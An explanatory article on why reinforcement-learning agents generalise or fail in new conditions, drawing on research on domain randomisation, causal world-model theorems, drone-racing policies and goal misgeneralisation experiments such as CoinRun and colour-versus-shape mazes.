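*Domain randomisation* means randomly varying the simulator's physics, sensors or layout during training. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that it often adds scenarios the agent could not have reached by exploring. For example, a robot cannot change its own mass through its actions, but a simulator can give it a different mass in every episode.

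A policy may learn a cautious response that works acceptably across the whole range of conditions, such as short steps that are safe on both dry and slippery ground. If it has access to recent observations and actions, it can instead adjust to the current episode.

A robot pushing boxes of unknown mass across a floor with almost no friction can work out a box's mass from how it moves. If the robot pushes with a force of 10 newtons and the box accelerates at 2 m/s², its mass must be 5 kg, because mass is force divided by acceleration. The robot can then choose its next push accordingly. A policy without memory can't make this inference, because it has no record of how hard it pushed. A neural network with memory can adjust its pushes without calculating the mass explicitly. If the mass varies in training, the network earns more reward when its pushes depend on how the box has just moved, so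 training favours that dependence.

If friction is also unknown, one push is not enough to separate the two unknowns, but two pushes of different strengths are. A policy does not need to tell some unknowns apart. A heavy box and a weak motor both reduce the acceleration that a command produces, and a stronger command corrects for either. This may explain why some policies work in conditions that the simulator left out. When ANYmal's foot sank into mud, for example, the joint readings may have been similar to those from a foot landing on lower ground.

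Engineers can also program this kind of inference by hand. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a framework in which a planner keeps probabilities for both the current state and which environment it is in. Suppose a robot's wheels slip on 10% of steps on a dry floor and 60% of steps on a wet one, and the two floors are equally likely at the start. After two slips in a row, the probability of a wet floor is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.01), or about 97%, and the planner should slow down. The paper does not test whether trained networks do anything similar.

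Memory has limits as an explanation. The condition has to leave some trace before it causes a failure, and a robot may fall on its first step onto black ice, before the policy can adapt. A network trained with boxes from 2 to 8 kg may also respond badly to a 12 kg box, even though dividing force by acceleration would still give the right mass.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Two theorems place limits on the idea that a policy relying on feedback and recent observations needs little knowledge of how the world works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not require an internal one.

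Richens and Everitt (*Robust agents learn causal world models*, 2024) prove that if an agent makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes to the variables in its environment, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's decisions alone. A *causal model* records which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what happens when someone changes one of them.

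In a simplified example, a delivery robot can cross a bridge or take a detour. Crossing scores 1 if the bridge is clear and −3 if it is icy, and the detour always scores 0, so crossing is better only when the probability of ice is below one quarter. An experimenter can control the frost and the ice, and tells the robot the probability of each change.

The experimenter first makes ice with probability r and otherwise prevents frost. The robot switches to the detour at r = 1/4, so there must be no ice without frost, since any extra ice would have made it switch sooner. Next, the experimenter makes frost with probability q and otherwise prevents it. The robot switches at q = 1/2, so frost must cause ice half the time, which gives the same 1/4 chance of ice. If frost had no effect on ice, the robot would never have switched. The experimenter has learned how frost affects ice by watching only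 which route the robot chooses.

The general proof applies this method to every variable that affects the outcome, however indirectly. *Regret* is the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. With zero regret, the observer can recover the causal model exactly in almost all environments. With a small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that to control the outcome under disturbance, the agent must take account of whatever directly affects it, then whatever affects those things, and so on.

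The theorem makes the demanding assumption that the agent does well under changes to every variable in the environment, in every mixture. It also assumes that the agent is told what each change is. This makes the theorem more general, because any agent that copes with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones. The most serious restriction for robotics is that the agent's decision must not alter the parts of the environment that affect its score, whereas a robot alters its surroundings and its own position with every step. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and proves that the conclusion still holds.

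The theorem by Richens and colleagues concerns new goals rather than changed environments. It covers an agent that can pursue many goals, including sequences of up to n steps such as "go to the door, then open it, then return". The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate relative to an optimal agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, and that the environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, each reachable from every other.

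An observer can then estimate how likely any action is to have any result. Suppose that pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The observer gives the agent a choice of two goals: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times, or press it 100 times and have the door open more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so if it switches when k is about 70, the door opens on about 70% of presses. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

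√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. An agent that succeeds at longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to succeed at longer sequences.

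*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose actions partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. When the agent's choices are partly random, the proof requires δ to be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

The theorems establish that the policy contains this information, which an observer could extract by querying it enough times, but none of this shows that an agent uses a model to plan. The theorems also do not apply to every kind of competence. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without containing any information about the environment's probabilities. Brooks's view may therefore still hold, at least for simple reflexes.

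Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Their theorem concerns new goals in a familiar environment, so it does not cover a robot on mud, which faces a changed one. The earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt does concern changed environments, but nobody has tested a walking robot under anything close to the full set of changes it requires. That theorem describes what a thoroughly robust agent would have to know, and does little to explain why a particular robot crossed a particular stretch of ground.

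A world model does not guarantee that an agent is robust, either. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a change, but learned models often become inaccurate in new conditions. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested agents that plan with an explicitly learned model of their environment. Most models' planning success rates fell sharply under even mild visual changes. The size of a model's prediction errors was also a poor predictor of which plans would fail.

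### Training without the noise

Although variety in training can help, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that an agent sometimes performs better if it trains in less noisy conditions than those it will face. The name comes from the example of a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors, without wind, and then plays better outdoors than someone who practised there.

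The team built simplified versions of the arcade games PacMan, Pong and Breakout and varied them to make 60 games in all. It added random noise to the transition probabilities in many of these, so that the game occasionally jumped to a normally impossible state. It then compared two types of agent in each noisy game, one trained in that game and the other trained in the original without noise. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and the team averaged the results over 500 agents of each type.

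In several games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with noise. The effect appeared with two learning algorithms and two ways of exploring. It also appeared with more natural changes, such as training against ghosts that moved at random and testing against ghosts that could teleport. With 500 agents in each group, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the low p-values show that the differences are real but not that they are large.

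Bono and colleagues explain the results by comparing the combinations of state and action each type of agent had tried. The agents trained without noise did as well or better when both types had tried nearly the same combinations, but the agents trained in the noisy version usually did better when the two had explored different parts of the game. In the tennis comparison, a player who never faced a smash while practising indoors will not have learned to return one.

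The paper's reported correlations do not fit this account. The team reports positive correlations, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong, between the difference in exploration and the gap in reward. As the team defines that gap, a positive correlation would mean that agents trained without noise did better when exploration differed more, which is the opposite of what the grouped comparison shows. The most likely explanation is that the subtraction in the definition is the wrong way round.

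Similar exploration explains only why training without noise need not hurt. A plausible reason it helps is that noise slows learning. When the same move leads to different results, an agent needs more attempts to learn how good the move is, and 1,000 episodes may not be enough. With unlimited practice, an agent trained in the noisy game should do at least as well there as one trained elsewhere. If slower learning is the reason, the advantage of training without noise might therefore shrink or disappear with longer training.

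Most of these agents stored a separate value for each state and action in a table, so they could not generalise between similar states as a neural network can. The team also repeated the PacMan experiments with a neural network, using 50 agents and 10,000 episodes, and reported the same pattern. It has not tested the effect on robots.

The results are consistent with the case for domain randomisation, because varying a robot's mass differs from adding random jumps to a game. A robot whose mass varies during training practises situations it would otherwise never meet, and with memory it can work out which mass it has. Random jumps in a game give the agent nothing to infer. If the agent would have explored the same states anyway, the jumps mostly make its estimates less reliable.

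## Why do other agents fail at a small change?

Drones trained by reinforcement learning have beaten human champions on fixed racetracks. But drones trained this way often crash almost immediately when someone rearranges the gates, even though the drone and the physics haven't changed.

In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), Green, Xing and colleagues at the University of Zurich compared specialist drone policies, each trained on one track, with a generalist trained on 96 simulated tracks at a time. They flew each policy 25 times on each of 40 simulated tracks held out of training. A run succeeded if the drone finished at least one lap without crashing. The specialists succeeded in 0.0% of runs and the generalist in 69.8%. A version of the generalist that located the gates through a simulated camera succeeded in 60.8%. A policy trained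 with an earlier method, which gradually reshapes the training tracks as the agent improves, succeeded in 2.4%.

In exchange, the generalist flew four well-known courses 14.52% slower, on average, than specialists trained on those courses. It also completed all four with a real drone, using a motion-capture system to track the drone's position.

Most of the 40 test tracks were new but similar to the generalist's training tracks, because the same generator produced 31 of them. The 69.8% figure therefore mainly measures interpolation. Green and colleagues have not shown how well the policy handles very different kinds of track, moving gates or new obstacles.

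### Two tests of a memorised route

The specialists observed the next two gates by relative position, which should have helped with similar turns on new tracks. To find out why it did not help enough, Green and colleagues made two small changes.

First they took a specialist trained on a figure-eight course and added a gate on the path it already flew, so the drone had no need to change course. It cleared the added gate, then lost stability and crashed.

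The extra gate changed the observations but not the correct actions. Suppose the original gates are 6 m apart and the new one is halfway between two of them. When the drone is 1 m from the new gate, the following gate is 3 m beyond the new one. In training, the following gate was always 6 m beyond, so the policy never had to respond to this combination. Once the drone passes the new gate, the observed gate positions match training again. The drone probably crashed because a few bad commands had already left it at a speed or tilt from which it had never practised recovering.

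In the second test, a specialist trained on one course flew another. At the first gate it turned right, the direction of the first turn on its training course. This was the wrong way, and it crashed.

Green and colleagues conclude that specialists end up following a fixed route that nobody gave them. More precisely, the specialists' responses are right only for the observations that occur along one route. They cannot be replaying a recorded sequence, because they have no memory beyond their last command. Each test is a single illustration, but a success rate of 0.0% on new tracks is consistent with this explanation.

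The team also examined the *critic*, a second network that learns during training to predict how much reward will follow from a given state. They mapped the critic's predictions as they varied the drone's horizontal position around the first gate of one course, keeping the rest of the observation fixed. The specialist's map has one narrow corridor of high values, while the generalist's has a broad region leading through the gate, as one would expect of a policy that can approach from many positions. The maps are weaker evidence than the crashes because the critic does not fly the drone. A low value outside the corridor could mean that the specialist would crash from there, or only that the critic had too little data to predict well.

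Researchers had already measured this kind of overfitting in video games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right (other researchers later moved it to find out what the agents were pursuing). Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. Reaching 96% on new levels took about 4,000 training levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, where closing the gap between performance on training levels and new ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. Training a drone on one track is comparable to training these agents on a single level.

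Varying one feature of the training environment prepares an agent only for changes in that feature. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) describes a racing policy that copes with randomly placed obstacles but fails on new track layouts. The paper attributes this failure to reinforcement learning's limited exploration and sample efficiency. The Zurich result suggests a simpler cause, that training varied the positions of the obstacles but not the track.

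### Which changes to training mattered

Green and colleagues removed parts of their training method one at a time and compared the resulting agents using a score that combines success with speed. The full method scored 0.165.

The choice of training tracks made the largest difference. The team's generator draws a smooth closed curve through random points and places gates at equal distances along it, facing the direction of travel. It rejects any track whose gates are too close together or too near the edge. Every track therefore has at least one smooth path through it. When the team placed and turned the gates at random instead, the score fell by half, to 0.081. Many random layouts are impossible to fly, or the agent learns very little from them.

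A second component replaces a track once the agent has stopped improving on it. The software calculates the rank correlation, ρ, between time and reward over the last 600 rounds of training on that track. A steady rise or fall gives a ρ near 1 or −1, and a flat record gives a ρ near 0. The chance of replacing the track in a given round is

1 / (1 + 1000ρ²).

The chance of replacement is 100% when the record is completely flat, 9% at ρ = 0.1, and 0.4% at ρ = 0.5. This rule raised the score by about 10% compared with keeping the same tracks throughout, while replacing tracks at random lowered it by 3%. The team ran this comparison without *weight decay*, a small penalty on large values in the network that discourages it from fitting incidental detail.

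Weight decay seems to have mattered more than the switching rule. The best version without weight decay scored about 0.11, so adding it accounts for the rise to 0.165 if nothing else differed between the runs. But it needs careful tuning, because ten times the best setting made performance worse or training unstable.

The agent also has to practise on different tracks at the same time. When Green and colleagues trained a single policy on four courses one after another, its success on each course fell to zero soon after they moved it to the next, and never recovered.

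### Optimal in training, stuck at test

A specialist that turns right at the first gate is doing what earned the most reward in training. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that the best policy for the training scenarios can be a poor one for new scenarios, even when both sets come from the same source.

They give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn every map perfectly, so reading the map earns more reward. If it misreads the maps in new zoos more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been better.

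The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to read new maps, because many ways of reading them fit the ones it trained on. Ghosh and colleagues treat each way as a possible world and the robot as uncertain which world it is in. A problem in which the agent cannot observe the full state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. They call this version an *epistemic POMDP*, because the hidden part of the state comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If J(π, M) is the return of policy π in world M, then

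expected test return of π = Σ P(M given the training data) × J(π, M),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. (The equation assumes that the probabilities assigned to the worlds before training were sound.) Standard training ignores this uncertainty and looks for the best policy in a single world.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing task. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to choose the right label from ten. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess scores −1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

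Suppose the training data leave a 60% chance that a new picture shows a shirt, a 30% chance that it shows a coat and a 10% chance that it shows a dress. An agent could respond in several ways:

| Strategy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Guess "shirt" every time | 0.4 × (−20) = −8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.5 |
| Guess at random each time, with the best fixed probabilities | about −1.7 |

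An agent with no memory of its earlier guesses does best if it picks each answer with a fixed probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is correct. This gives about 47% for shirt, 33% for coat and 19% for dress.

The first two strategies earn the same reward in training, because the agent has learned every picture's label and always guesses right the first time. It never needs a second guess, so it doesn't learn to change its answer after a mistake. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on 10,000 pictures, the resulting policy kept giving the same wrong answer to a new picture. Agents that switched to random guesses after a first mistake, or ruled out answers that had already failed, did better on new pictures.

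When an agent is uncertain, its best choice can be an action that would not be best in any of the worlds it might be in. Suppose a drone has to go left or right, with equal chances that each is correct. The correct turn scores 1, the wrong turn −2 and hovering 0. Either turn scores −0.5 on average, so the drone should hover, although an agent that knew the correct direction would never do so. Adding random actions in training does not solve this in general, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is about each situation.

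Ghosh and colleagues tried a partial remedy on four Procgen games. They trained four policies on overlapping sets of levels, penalised differences between them, and combined them into one. With 200 training levels, the combined policy beat plain PPO on new levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO got worse at new mazes as it trained and finished below the random policy it started from. The combined policy did not decline in this way.

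The argument explains why the drone turned the wrong way, but it is less useful for preventing the mistake. An agent that works by elimination needs a second attempt, and a drone that turns the wrong way at racing speed rarely gets one. This may be one reason memory did not help in Zurich, where a generalist with memory scored 13.4% lower than the one without, mainly because it completed fewer tracks. Green and colleagues' own explanation is that the drone's observations already contain nearly everything it needs.

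### Failures between skills

An agent can also do each part of a task well but fail when switching between parts. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) trained ANYmal in simulation on simple terrains, including stepping stones, pallets, gaps and walls up to 1 m high. They then tested it on four terrains that were new or combined several types. It failed more often there than in training, and they report that most failures happened during transitions between skills.

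One test course leads over stepping stones and rotated pallets to a high platform. The robot has to slow down on narrow footholds, then climb while keeping its hind feet precisely on them. In training, it had climbed from nearly flat floors, and no terrain put a high wall at the end of a row of pallets, so the robot could not reach the position where this climb starts.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many failures each cause produced, and transitions do not explain all of them. On another course, most failures came when the robot tried to climb obstacles it should have walked around. Its cameras could not see the whole obstacle, so it could mistake the obstacle for a higher platform.

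Network design also affected the results. A policy built from several specialised sub-networks did well on the training terrains but generalised very poorly. An earlier design, which selected the important parts of the terrain map without using information about the whole terrain, did well on irregular stepping stones but had difficulty with mixed courses. Adding a summary of the whole terrain improved results on those courses, which fits the idea that a robot needs to prepare for the next skill before it finishes the current one.

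Zhang and colleagues suggest that further training on a particular transition would probably fix it, but they know of no method that would fix all transitions at once. The number of possible transitions also grows quickly with the number of skills, and ten skills already have 90 possible transitions between them.

### Must generality cost performance?

Green and colleagues argue against a strict trade-off. Their generalist completed far more tracks than the earlier method and also cut lap times by an average of 37.73% on the three courses that both could finish. This shows that the earlier method was giving up more speed than it needed to. To find out whether generality itself has a cost, the better comparison is with the specialists, in simulation:

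| Course | Specialist's lap | Generalist's lap | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | 9% |

The generalist flew 14.52% slower on average, so its laps took 18% longer. The slowdown varied widely and was large on Kidney. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) found only a marginal gap between specialists and a racing policy trained on four tracks and tested on others.

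A generalist can also be a good starting point for a specialist. After further training on one course, the Zurich generalist matched or beat the lap times of a specialist trained from scratch, and needed only 23% as many training iterations. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, found a similar pattern with a policy tested on 12 simulated humanoids that it had not trained on. It earned about 85% of the specialists' return at first, and about 10% more than they did once it had trained further on each robot. But the Zurich experiment with successive courses suggests that a policy retrained in this way would lose much of its ability elsewhere.

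The clearest evidence that training one agent for varied conditions makes it slower comes from varying the drone itself. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (*One Net to Rule Them All*, 2025) trained one network to race two quadcopters of different sizes, and specialist networks for each. In simulation, the specialists crashed in practically every run on the other drone, while the general network crashed in 5.4% of runs on the smaller drone and 1.2% on the larger. In real 12-second flights, the general network passed 31 gates with the smaller drone and 46 with the larger, compared with 39 and 49 for the best specialists.

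The best specialists also trained with some variation. Ferede and colleagues varied each drone's simulated physics by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. The specialists trained without variation earned the highest rewards in simulation, but the one for the smaller drone passed only five to seven gates in real flight. The 30% versions flew reliably but slowly. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small quadcopter and recommends varying its main physical properties by 10% to 20%. A little generality therefore helps a policy transfer from simulation to real flight, but too much makes it slower.

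Variety can also improve performance on the training scenarios themselves. In a harder version of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that the average score on training levels fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. They suggest that easier levels teach skills that help with harder ones. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), a policy shared between humanoid robots usually did slightly worse than policies trained on a single robot, but it could get one robot off the ground when that robot's own policy could not.

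Whether a generalist must be slower than a specialist probably depends on what it can observe. A racing policy that observes the gates can respond differently on each track, so a large enough network could in principle fly each track as well as the specialist trained on it. But the Zurich generalist observes only the next two gates. A specialist has practised the whole course and can line up for a gate it does not yet observe, which may explain part of the difference in lap times.

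Ferede and colleagues' network did not receive the physical properties of the drone it was flying as input, so it had to respond in much the same way on both drones. Supplying those properties should reduce the resulting loss in performance, but in simulation neither this nor supplying recent states and actions instead clearly improved the reward. The team suspects the network needed longer training or different settings.

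## If the agent stays competent, is it pursuing the right goal?

Completing a new track shows that a drone can fly there, but not what it was steering for. Suppose that every gate in its training had a lamp on top. On any track with lamps on the gates, a drone that steers for the gates and a drone that steers for the lamps will fly almost the same path, so even a hundred clean laps on such tracks would fit both goals.

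*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this problem precisely. A *proxy goal* calls for nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training scenarios. A scenario is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the proxy does badly by the true goal. A track with the lamps mounted three metres to the left of the gates would be distinguishing. Fog, a crosswind or a heavier battery would be new to the drone and might test its skill severely, but none of them would move the lamps away from the gates.

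Goal misgeneralisation has two published definitions. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent earns a low reward in the new condition, and that its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like a fixed rule with no aim. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low". Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new condition, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. The racing drone that turned the wrong way at the first gate and crashed probably fits neither definition, since it achieved nothing that looks like a goal. Reward hacking doesn't fit either, because it involves a flawed reward that rewards the wrong behaviour, whereas an agent that misgeneralises had a correct reward and now scores poorly on it.

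### The moved coin and the bad guide

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The levels had far more variety than an agent needs to learn to handle new ones, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the team put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

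A simple count of coins would have hidden this. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment at the company Aligned AI, and their standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude program that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from surviving longer. Shah and colleagues checked the same thing by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as before. In the original study, the agent did slightly better than an invisible-coin baseline, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

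Besides "run to the right", the agent might have learned to head for the wall, because the coin had always been next to one. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. An evaluator who had inspected the critic instead of watching the agent would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

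Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent, which kept following its guide when the guide got the order wrong, is a more natural case, because they took it from an earlier study that was not designed to produce the failure. The simulated world was 32 metres square with five spheres, and the correct order changed every episode. The agent gained reward for correct visits and lost it for mistakes. In training, the guide sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to remember the route as well as to follow. In 100 test episodes with a guide that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake, but in training it had never encountered a guide that it should have stopped following.

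Goal misgeneralisation can also be partial. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a small grid collected apples for reward while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields that destroy monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. It still pursued shields less strongly than it would have if they had been its only goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The only change was the longer episode, which is easy to overlook when a robot trained on a short simulated course is put to work for a full day.

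### What 108 agents preferred

Each of these experiments separated one or two pairs of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured agents' preferences on a much larger scale, then tried to predict them from each agent's training.

Their agents saw an image of an 8 × 8 maze containing one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. There were 12 possible objects, in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy on a second goal, either red or black. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12.

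The tests presented two objects at once, a situation these agents had never seen. Adding one colour and two shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If object A has score V(A), the agent should choose it over B with probability

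1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means choosing A about 76% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores picked the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get about half. This average leaves out near-ties, and it covers 298 agents, because it includes 190 more that trained with a distractor object in the maze.

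On average, shape affected the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, but there were exceptions to the average, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which mostly went for red objects.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and held back its preference for the new one. An agent that went from a red diamond to a red cross preferred red more strongly than before, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. An evaluator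 who knows only the last stage of an agent's training could therefore miss the goal it will pursue.

### Predicting a preference from training history

Brown and Young's *latent policy gradient* method replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. They determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value.

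1. It simulates the first stage of training. The chance that the agent reaches its goal is p = e^v / (1 + e^v), and 100 small steps adjust the ten numbers to increase p. A bonus for remaining uncertain stops p from climbing all the way to 1.
2. If there is a second stage, it repeats the process with the new goal, starting from wherever the first stage ended.
3. It predicts the agent's choice between objects A and B. The probability of A is e^v(A) / (e^v(A) + e^v(B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
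4. It compares the predictions with what the agents did and adjusts 57 settings, which all the agents share, to reduce the error. These settings determine how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another.

With the fitted settings, we can follow the red diamond and the red cross through the calculation. In the simplest version, every value starts at zero and each stage runs until the goal's value reaches its final level of 1.43.

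| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross only | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 0.60 because the agent values red. The second stage has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to red, so the cross shape ends up with about a third of the value it would otherwise have had. The diamond keeps nearly all of its value because the second stage provides almost no training signal to change it. Brown and Young observed this pattern in the real agents.

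The method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases when reaching neither object counted as a possible outcome, and in 79.03% when only the two objects were compared. The second figure is fairer to compare with 89.73%. Knowing an agent's training history is therefore useful, but less useful than watching it choose. A version that ignored the first stage of training scored 71.69%.

Those accuracy figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the settings. They also tested the method on agents it had not been fitted to, using an error measure that is zero for perfect predictions and 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely. The error was 0.151 on the agents used for fitting and 0.153 on the held-out ones. When they fitted the method to one-stage agents alone, it predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half the error of the equal-likelihood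 guess. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well overall, so the order of the stages mattered less than the red cross case suggests.

This work covers one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze. The method also assumes that the value an agent places on a red cross is the sum of the values it places on "red" and "cross". That suits objects defined by colour and shape, but may not suit a goal such as "land gently unless the battery is low".

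### The same training can produce different goals

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and a second run might have produced a different preference. In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it preferred the familiar colour to the familiar shape.

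Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated that experiment in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents in different versions. In the first version, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting values and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred it, while others still chose the gem.

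This seems to have happened because the agents had not learned "yellow" or "line". A screen makes yellow from red and green light, and the network receives the two as separate grids of numbers. An agent could find the yellow line through either grid, and which one it used depended on chance. One that relied on the green grid would go for a green line and appear to care about shape. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the colour grids explain much, but not all, of the behaviour.

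There were also rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An evaluator should therefore test the exact policy to be deployed, because results from another run of the same training may not apply to it.

### Separating the features

The evaluator should first list everything that correlated with reward in training, including the target's colour, shape and position, objects that were always near it, the behaviour of other agents, and intermediate steps towards the reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to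 detect or more common than the real goal, so those should be at the top of the list.

Evaluators next build tests in which the listed features no longer appear together, and record which one the agent follows. Suppose a delivery drone was trained to land on a painted pad, which in every training scenario was in the north corner of a yard, beside a mast. The drone could have learned to land on the pad, beside the mast or in the north corner.

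| Test layout | If it seeks the pad | If it seeks the mast | If it seeks the north corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, strong wind | North | North | North |
| Pad in the south, mast in the north | South | North | North |
| Pad in the south, mast in the east | South | East | North |

The windy test is useful for measuring skill, but it cannot show which of the three goals the drone is pursuing. The second layout can show that the drone is not seeking the pad, but not what it is seeking instead. Only in the third layout would each goal lead the drone to land in a different place.

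Suppose in 50 flights with the third layout the drone lands beside the mast 40 times, on the pad seven times and in the north corner once, and crashes twice. The evaluator should paint over the pad and fly another 50 times before counting the seven landings as evidence that the drone sometimes seeks the pad. If it still lands on that spot six times, perhaps because the spot lies near the route to the mast, the seven landings are very weak evidence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran a similar check and found that an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the real one. They therefore treated 80%, not 100%, as a full preference.

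The evaluator also has to rule out a lack of skill, and can do so with a test where the pad and the mast are both in the south of the yard. If the drone lands there without trouble, it can reach the south and land, so its choice of the mast in the earlier test came from its goal. If it crashes or hovers, the earlier result may be a capability failure.

The description "seeks the mast" may still be too broad, just as "runs to the end" was in CoinRun. The drone might be following the mast's lamp, its height or its shadow, and each possibility needs its own test if the delivery sites differ in that feature. Moving the pad by small amounts also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes that usually had cheese in one corner, then tested it in a single maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. The map of results showed where the mouse could still find the cheese,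 which a single average would have hidden.

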